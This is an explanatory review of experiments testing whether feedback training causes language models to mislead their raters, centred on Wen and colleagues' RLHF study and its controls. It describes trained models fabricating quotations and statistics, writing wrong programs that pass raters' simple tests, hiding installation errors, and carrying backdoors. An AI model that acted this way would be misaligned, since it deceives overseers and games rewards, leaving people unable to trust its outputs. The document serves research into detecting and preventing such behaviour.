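# Does training on feedback cause manipulation? Experiments that vary the rater's weaknesses and the amount of training

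## Feedback training and what a causal test must vary

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on judgements of its responses. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score the model's responses, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through some form of RLHF.

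A "rater" is whoever supplies the feedback, whether a paid evaluator, a user, or another model standing in for either. Raters make mistakes. Someone with three minutes to judge a long document may approve an answer that a closer reader would reject, and training that follows approval then makes such answers more common. "Manipulation" means behaviour that raises a rating by misleading the rater or exploiting a weakness, whether or not the model plans it. Researchers have found trained models that do this. Showing that the feedback caused it is harder, and requires an experiment that changes something about the feedback while keeping the rest fixed.

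### Training on ratings, step by step

Feedback training usually starts from a model that has already learned from examples of good answers through supervised fine-tuning. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

The developer feeds the policy a batch of prompts and draws two or more responses to each. Raters say which response they prefer. From their choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that predicts the ratings and replaces the raters for the rest of training, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores r:

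P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen by the rater. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, those answers get higher scores whether or not they are correct.

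In the next step, the policy update, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of the high-scoring responses and lowers that of the rest. This cycle repeats many times. Most recipes also penalise the policy more the further it drifts from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which come with no second response to compare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained on simulated ratings of this kind with a method that needs no pairs. The simplest procedure, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses, scores them and keeps the one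 with the highest score. Best-of-n is useful for studying the effects of selection by rating because it is easy to analyse exactly.

### True quality, the rater's judgement and the training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward is true quality, meaning whether the program works or the answer is right. Measuring it requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The human reward is the judgement of an individual rater who has limited time, takes shortcuts and overlooks subtle errors. The proxy reward is the number that training optimises, usually a reward model's prediction of the human judgement.

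A policy can raise the proxy without convincing anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that Paulus and colleagues trained in 2017 on a word-overlap score. The model produced barely readable summaries that scored highly. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want, but any reader would reject the summaries. The problem is worse when a response wins over the rater without being better, because the human judgement that people would use to catch it has failed. A rater's exploitability is how far a response can raise its rating in this way.

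Wen and colleagues hypothesise that the proxy and the human share the same flaws. If people fall for rhetoric, a reward model that learned from people will score rhetoric highly, and a policy trained against it may learn to fool people too. That last step needs separate evidence, because the policy is trained only on the proxy's scores and what it learns to exploit there may not work on human readers. An experiment that compares the training reward with the truth therefore shows only reward hacking. To show manipulation, the experimenters have to bring raters back after training and measure how often they accept wrong outputs.

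### Other explanations for a misleading model

Suppose a trained model defends a false answer and a rater approves it. The feedback may have had nothing to do with it.

The model may have behaved this way before anyone rated it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies) from five families of open models, ranging from base models, trained only on raw text, to the released versions. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. Every base model already deferred to the claim and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. People call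 both behaviours sycophancy, and anyone who tested only the released models would have blamed feedback for both and been wrong about deference to a claim in the prompt.

The same experiment showed that counting changed answers can understate a claim's influence. A model changes its answer only if the claim's effect is at least as large as the margin by which the model initially favored that answer. Later training tends to widen this margin, so a released model can change its answer less often than its base model even when the claim affects both equally.

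Lack of ability can also look like deceit. A model that cannot solve a problem still writes a fluent argument for some answer, and the argument will persuade some readers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, guard against this by counting agreement with a false belief only where the prompt conveys that belief, since failures of competence occur without any such cue. Studies with human raters instead use the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct. Because the rate covers only wrong outputs, a model that makes more mistakes does not automatically score worse. But if a model learns to solve the easy problems, its remaining errors are on hard ones, where raters do worse anyway. Wen and colleagues deal with this by computing the rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

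Finally, the experimental set-up may have produced the behaviour. In the human part of their study, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explicitly prompted the model to deceive its readers. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) wrote flawed reward signals that led towards known kinds of misbehaviour. Researchers can use such set-ups to establish that a model can mislead and to study what follows when it does, but not to determine whether ordinary ratings from well-meaning people would have taught the same behaviour.

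### Incentive, behaviour and intent

The claim that feedback makes models manipulative can be about a system's incentives, its behaviour or its intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training, but the trained system may not behave that way. Under the paper's definition, a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective.

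Training that creates an incentive to manipulate may still not produce manipulation, because the training is too short, there is too little data, the model is too weak, or the policy settles on another way of scoring well. Without such an incentive, a model can still pick up manipulative habits by imitating internet text, and a randomly initialised model could in principle manipulate by luck. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

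The claims about incentive, behaviour and intent each need different evidence. One can establish the incentive without training a model, by showing raters honest and misleading responses of equal quality and seeing which they score higher. Establishing the behaviour requires training a model and measuring what it does. Intent is harder to establish, since a policy may learn a confident tone because confident answers scored higher, and so exploit a weakness of its raters without representing the raters at all. One way to test for intent is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) did with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. An experiment that only compares training conditions can support the claims about incentive and behaviour but cannot settle the one about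 intent.

### The prediction, with numbers

If feedback causes manipulation through raters' weaknesses, manipulation should rise with training when the rater is exploitable but not otherwise. The evidence must therefore show an interaction, meaning that the effect of training depends on the rater. The smallest adequate design trains copies of one starting model under two raters, one exploitable and one not, with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of training, and measures manipulation before and after.

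Suppose a model's responses are correct 50% of the time, plainly wrong 40% of the time, and wrong but convincing 10% of the time. For each prompt, a rater looks at n responses and keeps the one they rate highest. At n = 1 there is no selection. A larger n means more optimisation pressure (a stronger push towards high ratings).

The fooled rater slightly prefers a convincing error to a correct answer, and prefers both to a plain error. The rater therefore keeps a convincing error whenever at least one of the n candidates is one, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The rater keeps a correct answer only when no candidate is a convincing error and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ.

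The checking rater picks a correct answer whenever there is one. If all n candidates are wrong, which happens with probability 0.5ⁿ, it picks one at random. One in five wrong responses is convincing, so the rater picks a convincing error with probability 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | Fooled rater keeps a convincing error | Fooled rater keeps a correct answer | Checking rater keeps a convincing error | Checking rater keeps a correct answer |
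|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 63% | 1.25% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0.0003% | 99.998% |

Between n = 1 and n = 16, the share of convincing errors rises by 71.5 percentage points under the fooled rater and falls by 10 points under the checking rater. The difference between these changes, 81.5 points, estimates the effect of exploitability. From n = 1 to n = 4, the changes are +24.4 and −8.75 points, a difference of 33.1 points.

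Both arms start at 10% here, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the answer, but in a real study it often does. If the outcome is how many errors the rater accepts, a rater who can check will accept fewer even from the untrained model. If we compared the arms only after training, we would mistake that initial difference for an effect of training.

Under the fooled rater, the share of correct answers rises from 50% at n = 1 to 63% at n = 4, then falls to 18.5%. Moderate pressure from a bad rater therefore made this model more accurate, and an experimenter who stopped at n = 4 and measured only accuracy would have called the training a success. But convincing errors had already grown from 20% of all errors at n = 1 to 93% at n = 4.

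The result also depends on whether the rater prefers convincing errors or merely fails to detect them. If the rater cannot tell convincing errors from correct answers and picks between them at random, convincing errors rise from 10% to about 16.7% and correct answers rise to 83%, however large n becomes. If the rater slightly prefers correct answers, convincing errors nearly disappear. Selection drives convincing errors towards 100% only if the rater prefers them at least slightly.

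### When selection amplifies a behaviour

The same logic holds for training that changes the policy itself. Shapira and colleagues analyse the standard objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A parameter β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let g be 1 for a misleading response and 0 for any other. For a given prompt, the change in the rate of misleading responses is then

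change = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses and Z is the rescaling factor. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

For small β, misleading responses become more common if their mean reward exceeds that of the other responses. For large β, comparing means can give the wrong answer, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. A few misleading responses with extremely high rewards can then make such responses more common even if their mean reward is lower. Finding no effect under weak pressure therefore doesn't rule out an effect under strong pressure, and measurements at several levels are more informative than a single before-and-after pair.

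The formula also depends on how often the behaviour already occurs. If the starting model never produces convincing errors, reweighting its responses cannot create them. This is true of the idealised solution, but an actual network can generalise from one kind of response to another. Still, the starting frequency seems to matter in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models a behaviour's growth during reinforcement learning from its frequency beforehand and its average advantage under the reward. The corresponding equation for reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains of reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

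Covariance also complicates the control condition. The obvious comparison for an exploitable rater is a ground-truth reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that this reward can increase sycophancy too. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. In five conditions, each prompt contained a hint from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. They tested whether the model's answers followed the hints on 512 questions, each shown with two different wrong hints.

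Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints, the effect was near zero. With four answer options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, so hints at that level carried no information. The models learned to agree with the user without fooling a rater, because agreeing was a good way to be correct in training. They kept agreeing when it no longer led to correct answers.

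An experimenter who used the 75% condition as the control would see sycophancy rise in both arms and might conclude that the rater's weakness made no difference. The control must remove the advantage of the behaviour under study. Correct rewards do this only if the behaviour does not help the model find correct answers. The checking rater in the worked example removes the advantage, because a convincing error is by definition incorrect.

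### What it takes for a worse policy to win

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a rater must misjudge for training to favour the worse of two policies, when the rater sees only part of what the system did.

Write Q for a policy's average true quality and O for the average reward from a rater with a partial view. The evaluation error E is the difference, O − Q, and is positive when the policy looks better than it is. Let policy A be truly better than policy B, and suppose that B nevertheless does at least as well on observed reward:

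O(B) ≥ O(A)

Since O = Q + E for each policy,

Q(B) + E(B) ≥ Q(A) + E(A)

and therefore

E(B) − E(A) ≥ Q(A) − Q(B)

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that the error in B's favour must exceed the error in A's favour by at least the quality lost.

For the fooled rater, an accepted response counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, ignoring the rater's slight preference for convincing errors. Selection from four candidates has true quality 0.630 and observed reward 0.974, an error of 0.344. Selection from sixteen has true quality 0.185 and observed reward of almost exactly 1, an error of 0.815. Going from four candidates to sixteen lowers quality by 0.445 and raises the error by 0.471, so observed reward rises by 0.026.

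The inequality applies once a worse policy has been chosen over a better one, and whether training will find such a policy is an empirical question. A larger error also does not always mean more deception. Lang and colleagues split the error into overestimation minus underestimation, so it can grow because overestimation rises or because underestimation falls. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace, and a trusting rater then overestimates the result. They call this deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation is silent by default, and a sceptical rater takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the step. The policy learns to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. The rater now has an accurate picture but a worse result,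 which they call overjustification. Quality can fall alongside good ratings in both cases, so only a direct measure of overestimation, such as the false positive rate, can distinguish them.

These examples also show that how exploitable a rater is depends on what the rater believes as well as what the rater sees. In the simulated version of the software task, raising the rater's suspicion of silent logs made the learned policy switch from hiding errors to ordinary logging, at exactly the threshold the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knows the policy completely and reasons perfectly about it, observed and true returns are equal on average, even though the rater still sees only part of what happened.

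### Measuring optimisation pressure

The other factor in the interaction is the amount of training. Researchers measure it by the number of update steps, the number n of candidates in best-of-n, the parameter β, or the distance between the trained policy and its starting point. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. For best-of-n with no tied scores, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. The optimisation horizon is a separate setting that determines how many later steps' rewards count when training adjusts the current step.

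Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens as this distance grows. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of responses, and the labels trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

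best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the pressure parameter above. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000.

Plain noise would not produce this fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score normally distributed and the noise either normal or tightly bounded, stronger selection would partly favor noise, but the gold score would keep rising. A decline means that the noise has some other distribution or that the proxy errs systematically. Likewise, in the worked example, raters who choose randomly between correct answers and convincing errors slow progress, while raters who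 consistently prefer the errors reverse it.

These curves are an analogy for manipulation. They track the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, whereas manipulation concerns the gap between that source and the truth, and nobody in the experiment was fooled. The shape of the curves carries over, so a measurement at one level of optimization pressure may fall on either side of the peak. The shape also does not depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

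Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward. Comparisons of two raters should therefore use the same algorithm. Even then, the same number of steps may not apply the same optimization pressure, since one reward may be easier to increase than another, so it helps to report the gain in training reward alongside the step count.

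The amount of rating data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound on improvement that grows with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. In their main test, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. More comparisons allow more optimisation before gold reward peaks. In this study and the one by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold model defines quality, so extra labels bring the proxy closer to the truth. If the labels came from a person who prefers convincing errors, adding more would bring the proxy closer to that preference.

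## Question answering and programming: human-like ratings against correct answers

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used human judges, whereas Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that imitate human judgement and asked people to judge the outputs from before and after training. They then repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only. Most of the causal claim depends on this repeat, which takes up less than a page of an appendix. Without it, the change in the models could be an effect of reinforcement learning in general.

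### The tasks and the training rewards

Both tasks have known correct answers. The question-answering task uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Three to five people chose the correct option, working without a time limit. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model picks an option and writes an argument for it. The programming task uses APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test.

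The starting models were Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 reference programs. Both have about seven billion parameters and are weak by current standards. The researchers then used PPO to train the first model on 8,525 questions and the second on 2,165 programming problems.

They used three training rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for question answering learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts for a 2024 study of debate, and had told the judges to do their best, with no time limit.
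- A general reward model, also for question answering, learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read the outputs of two models and pick the better one.
- For programming there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own and had avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 to the rest. A test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

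The two-test reward resembled a human rater quite closely. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, while the correlation between raters was 0.63. The full set of tests, which defines correctness, had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49. So the reward misses at least some of the same errors that the raters miss.

### How people judged the outputs

For question answering, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept 10. They dropped people who were inaccurate, careless or cheating. In question answering, they especially dropped those who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. This screening probably left raters who were harder to fool than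 the average hire.

Question-answering raters had three minutes to decide which option was correct and could consult the passage and the model's argument. Programming raters had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program on them. No rater knew whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one, or saw the same question twice.

Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so "Unsure", the 50% option, counted as a rejection. This matters in the control condition.

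Wen and colleagues chose a payment scheme to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the raters' confidence levels as true probabilities. In programming, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. "Unsure" earned $2. If p is the rater's chance of being right, full confidence earned 1 + 8p dollars on average and 75% confidence earned 2 + 2p, so full confidence paid better whenever p was above one in six. A rater who was guessing would have earned most by claiming to be certain.

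### Approval rose and correctness did not

Approval rose in all three set-ups, with little or no gain in correctness. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model, while correctness fell by 1.8 points.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Raters whose error rate rose |
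|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudged, either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. Random guessing on a two-option question would give 50%. Raters had the passage to check against, but they did barely better than guessing after the language model was trained with the general reward model, and worse than guessing after it was trained with the task-specific one.

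Each false positive rate comes from about 100 questions, because it covers only those that both the starting and trained models got wrong. For each set-up, the researchers drew 200 questions, balanced between those both models got right and those both got wrong, and another 50 that only one model got right. They reweighted the other measures to restore the natural proportions. If each output received one judgement, which is about what the paper's 150 hours of rating time would allow, chance could move the difference between two false positive rates by about 13 points in either direction. The measured rises of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points are all larger.

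The published figures also show which mistakes became more common. Take all outputs together, and let FP be the share that are wrong but accepted and FN the share that are correct but rejected. Then

error rate = FP + FN

approval − correctness = FP − FN

The second line is Lang and colleagues' signed evaluation error, which is overestimation minus underestimation. Half the sum of the two lines is FP. With the general reward model, the error rate rose by 7.4 points and approval minus correctness rose by 11.2, so wrongly accepted outputs rose by 9.3 points and wrongly rejected ones fell by 1.9. In programming, if we treat the small change in correctness as zero, wrongly accepted programs rose by about 14 points and wrongly rejected ones hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, the same approximation gives a rise of about 11 points in wrong answers accepted and about 5 points in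 correct answers rejected. Training increased both kinds of rater error in that case, so the increase in approval alone understates how much worse the raters became.

A few gullible raters could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models. The error rate rose for most raters in every set-up. Paired t-tests gave a p-value of 0.003 for each of the two question-answering set-ups and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters.

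In programming, raters did not try less hard on the trained model's outputs. They spent 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 for the starting model, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The evidence for question answering is weaker because raters used the full three minutes for both models, so the time they spent could not show a difference in attention.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

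Both question-answering models made up evidence. The starting model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, while the trained model's was more persuasive. For one question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed, saying the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model was also better at choosing real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong option. Checking the quotations against the text does not expose this.

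The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and false causal steps in its reasoning were harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Training had not used the raters' tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried. Training the model to pass two simple tests had also helped its programs pass other simple tests, the kind that raters wrote.

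The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more branching, which made them harder to read. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These changes may not all have the same cause. The two-test reward is based on running the program and ignores how it is written, so it gave the model no direct reason to write obscure code. The code may have become less readable because the model patched programs until they passed. This still made the raters easier to fool, but the reward explains why the programs passed simple tests much better than it explains why the code was tangled.

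### Intended and unintended misleading behaviour

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, and contrast it with "I-Sophistry", which researchers induce on purpose. "Unintended" here means that the developers did not design a reward, fine-tuning data or a prompt to produce the behaviour.

The human study by Sharma and colleagues does not meet this standard because of its prompt, the backdoored model of Hubinger and colleagues because of its data and prompt, and the training by Denison and colleagues because of its reward. Wen and colleagues also require that people are misled. That excludes a well-known boat-racing program that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly, since anyone watching could see that it was not racing.

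Wen and colleagues tested whether a method for detecting intended sophistry would also detect the unintended kind. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They built it by comparing the activations when the model answered yes and no to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI. On the backdoored model, the probe separated flawed from sound programs with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and searched over many settings, but even the best result was little better than chance on their own trained model.

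They conclude that the two kinds of behaviour can differ inside the model, and that defences need testing on the unintended kind. Another possibility is that their model often has no internal sign that its program is wrong. A backdoored model writes vulnerable code in response to a trigger, so a probe has two distinct states to tell apart, but a model that has only learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no second state. Either way, the failed probe doesn't show what caused the errors to become convincing.

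The label "unintended" is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the set-up was too unrealistic to justify the label, chiefly because training cut the texts short. In a reply within a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues describe the flaws in the rewards as part of the design of a "model organism", a system built to study a problem. They say they did not intend for human raters to be deceived, and they call intentionality a spectrum. A forum commenter objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural and that others had cited it that way.

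Testing whether training exploits a flawed reward requires a flawed reward, so making the reward exploitable on purpose doesn't weaken the experiment as a test of cause. It does matter when judging how far the result applies to ordinary training, where developers try to remove such flaws.

### Training on correct answers instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the ground truth. In question answering, the model earned a reward if and only if it picked the correct option, and in programming, if and only if its program passed every APPS test. People then judged outputs for 160 questions drawn at random from the original 250.

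Correctness rose in both tasks, which indicates that the training code worked. Approval rose only slightly or even fell. Raters mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often than after training on the human-like rewards, and any rise in the false positive rate was much smaller. Wen and colleagues infer that flaws in the human-like rewards had caused the models to exploit human weaknesses.

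Both arms start from the same model, and the false positive rate rises much more under the human-like rewards than in the control, which is the predicted interaction. Reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to produce the effect. However, attributing the effect to the raters' weaknesses requires that the two rewards differ only in that respect. The programming rewards come much closer to meeting this condition than the question-answering rewards do.

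### In question answering, the control also removes the reward for arguing

The human-like reward models scored the model's answer together with its argument, while the ground-truth reward depended only on which option the model picked.

The idealised solution from Shapira and colleagues shows what follows. Here a response is an answer plus an argument, and the reward r depends only on the answer, so

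new P(answer, argument) ∝ old P(answer) × e^(βr(answer)) × old P(argument given answer)

The reward changes how often the model picks each answer but does not change the last factor. For a given question and wrong answer, the model should produce the same arguments with the same probabilities as before, and raters should accept them equally often. In the ideal case, the control's false positive rate on a fixed set of questions therefore cannot change, whether raters are easy or impossible to fool.

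A real network uses the same parameters for answers and arguments, so the arguments could still drift. The control is a useful check that this drift does not make the arguments persuasive. But it removes both the opportunity to win approval for a wrong answer and any reason to argue well for a right one.

Wen and colleagues report that the model's arguments after ground-truth training were generally unconvincing and led people to choose "unsure". Question-answering raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, so they would presumably have earned more by guessing. Because "unsure" counts as a rejection, an unconvincing argument for a wrong answer lowers the false positive rate even if the rater has found no mistake in it. An equally unconvincing argument for a correct answer lowers approval and adds to the rater's errors. This helps explain why the model became more accurate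 with so little gain in approval.

The false positive rate in this arm may be low because none of the answers were persuasive, so it does not show that raters could detect the errors.

A better-matched control would keep rewarding the argument and change only how well the rater can check it. Experts with the full passage and unlimited time could judge the answer and argument together, rewarding a clear, well-supported argument only when the answer is right. The false positive rate might still rise, because a model that learns to argue coherently for correct answers may also argue more coherently for its remaining wrong ones, and the starting model's incoherence was one of the things that made its errors easier to spot. Comparing this arm with one that uses hurried raters would measure the effect of exploitability separately from the effect of learning to argue.

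The main results are some evidence that the model had not simply learned to argue better. If it had, raters should also have accepted more of its correct answers. With the general reward model, wrongly accepted answers rose by 9.3 points, while wrongly rejected answers fell by only 1.9. With the task-specific reward model, they apparently rose. However, arguments for correct answers may have been fairly coherent from the start, leaving less to improve.

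### Programming gives the cleaner contrast

Both programming rewards run the program and return 1 or 0. They differ only in how many tests the program must pass. The two simplest tests belong to the full set, so every program that earns the ground-truth reward also earns the two-test reward. The results differ only for wrong programs that pass the two simplest tests, which receive 1 in the first arm and 0 in the control.

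Suppose that on some problem the starting model writes a correct program 20% of the time, a wrong program that passes the two simplest tests 20% of the time, and a program that fails at least one of those tests 60% of the time. Suppose also that training multiplies the probability of each rewarded program by four, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one.

| | Starting model | Two-test reward | All-tests reward |
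|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 36.4% | 50% |
| Wrong, passes the two simplest tests | 20% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fails at least one of the two | 60% | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Share of wrong programs that pass the two | 25% | 57.1% | 25% |

Under the two-test reward, the share of wrong programs that pass the simple tests more than doubles. Under the all-tests reward, it stays at 25%, because every wrong program earns zero reward. A rater who relies on simple tests would therefore accept a larger share of wrong programs after training on the two-test reward, and about the same share after training on the all-tests reward. Wen and colleagues found this pattern.

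The control also leaves the false positive rate unchanged in programming, but for the right reason. There is no separate argument to reward, so the control removes only the reward for errors that pass a superficial check, which is the weakness under study. Convincing errors also bring no advantage under the ground-truth reward, whereas agreeing with mostly correct hints did in the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues.

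In the example, the two-test reward also raises the share of correct programs, from 20% to 36.4%, but in the experiment correctness barely rose. One likely reason is that the model could almost never solve many of the problems. If it never writes a correct program for a problem, the two-test reward can only make wrong programs that pass the two tests more common, and the all-tests reward gives it nothing to learn from.

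Fewer programs pass every test than pass two, so the control, which is rewarded only for passing every test, receives reward less often, and the same number of updates may change it less. Some of the difference in false positive rates could therefore reflect weaker optimisation pressure in the control. Its correctness rose, so it did learn, but it may still have changed less than the other model. Comparing checkpoints of the two models at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help test this.

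The control's remaining errors may also come from harder problems, since a model trained on all the tests will solve some problems that the two-test model does not. That would raise the control's false positive rate and make the observed gap smaller than the true effect.

Wen and colleagues also found that programming raters became more confident and better calibrated after the model's ground-truth training, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This would be expected if the model's programs passed more tests because they were correct. But the payments rewarded claims of certainty, so the raters' judgements of right and wrong are stronger evidence than their stated confidence.

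### How precise the comparison is

The control has fewer judgements than the main study. The starting model got about half the sampled questions wrong, so at most about 80 of the control's 160 judgements can count towards its false positive rate, and fewer once training had fixed some of those errors. With one independent judgement per output, chance could move the gap between the two trained models' false positive rates by about 14 points either way. In programming, the rate rose by 18.3 points under the two-test reward, so the gap would exceed 14 points only if the control's rate rose by less than about 4 points.

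This calculation is rough. Comparing both models on the same questions would narrow the margin, while reliance on the same ten raters would widen it. Wen and colleagues tested whether scores changed significantly from before to after training, but they did not test the difference between the arms, which is the comparison that bears on the cause. Each arm also has only one trained policy. A policy trained with different random choices might learn other habits, and judging more outputs from the same policy would not reveal this.

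### Raters' time and ability stayed the same

The experiment introduces the raters' weaknesses through the training reward. The people who judged the outputs had the same time limits and came from the same screened pools throughout. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest testing more and less capable raters. They also asked the raters only whether an output was correct, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

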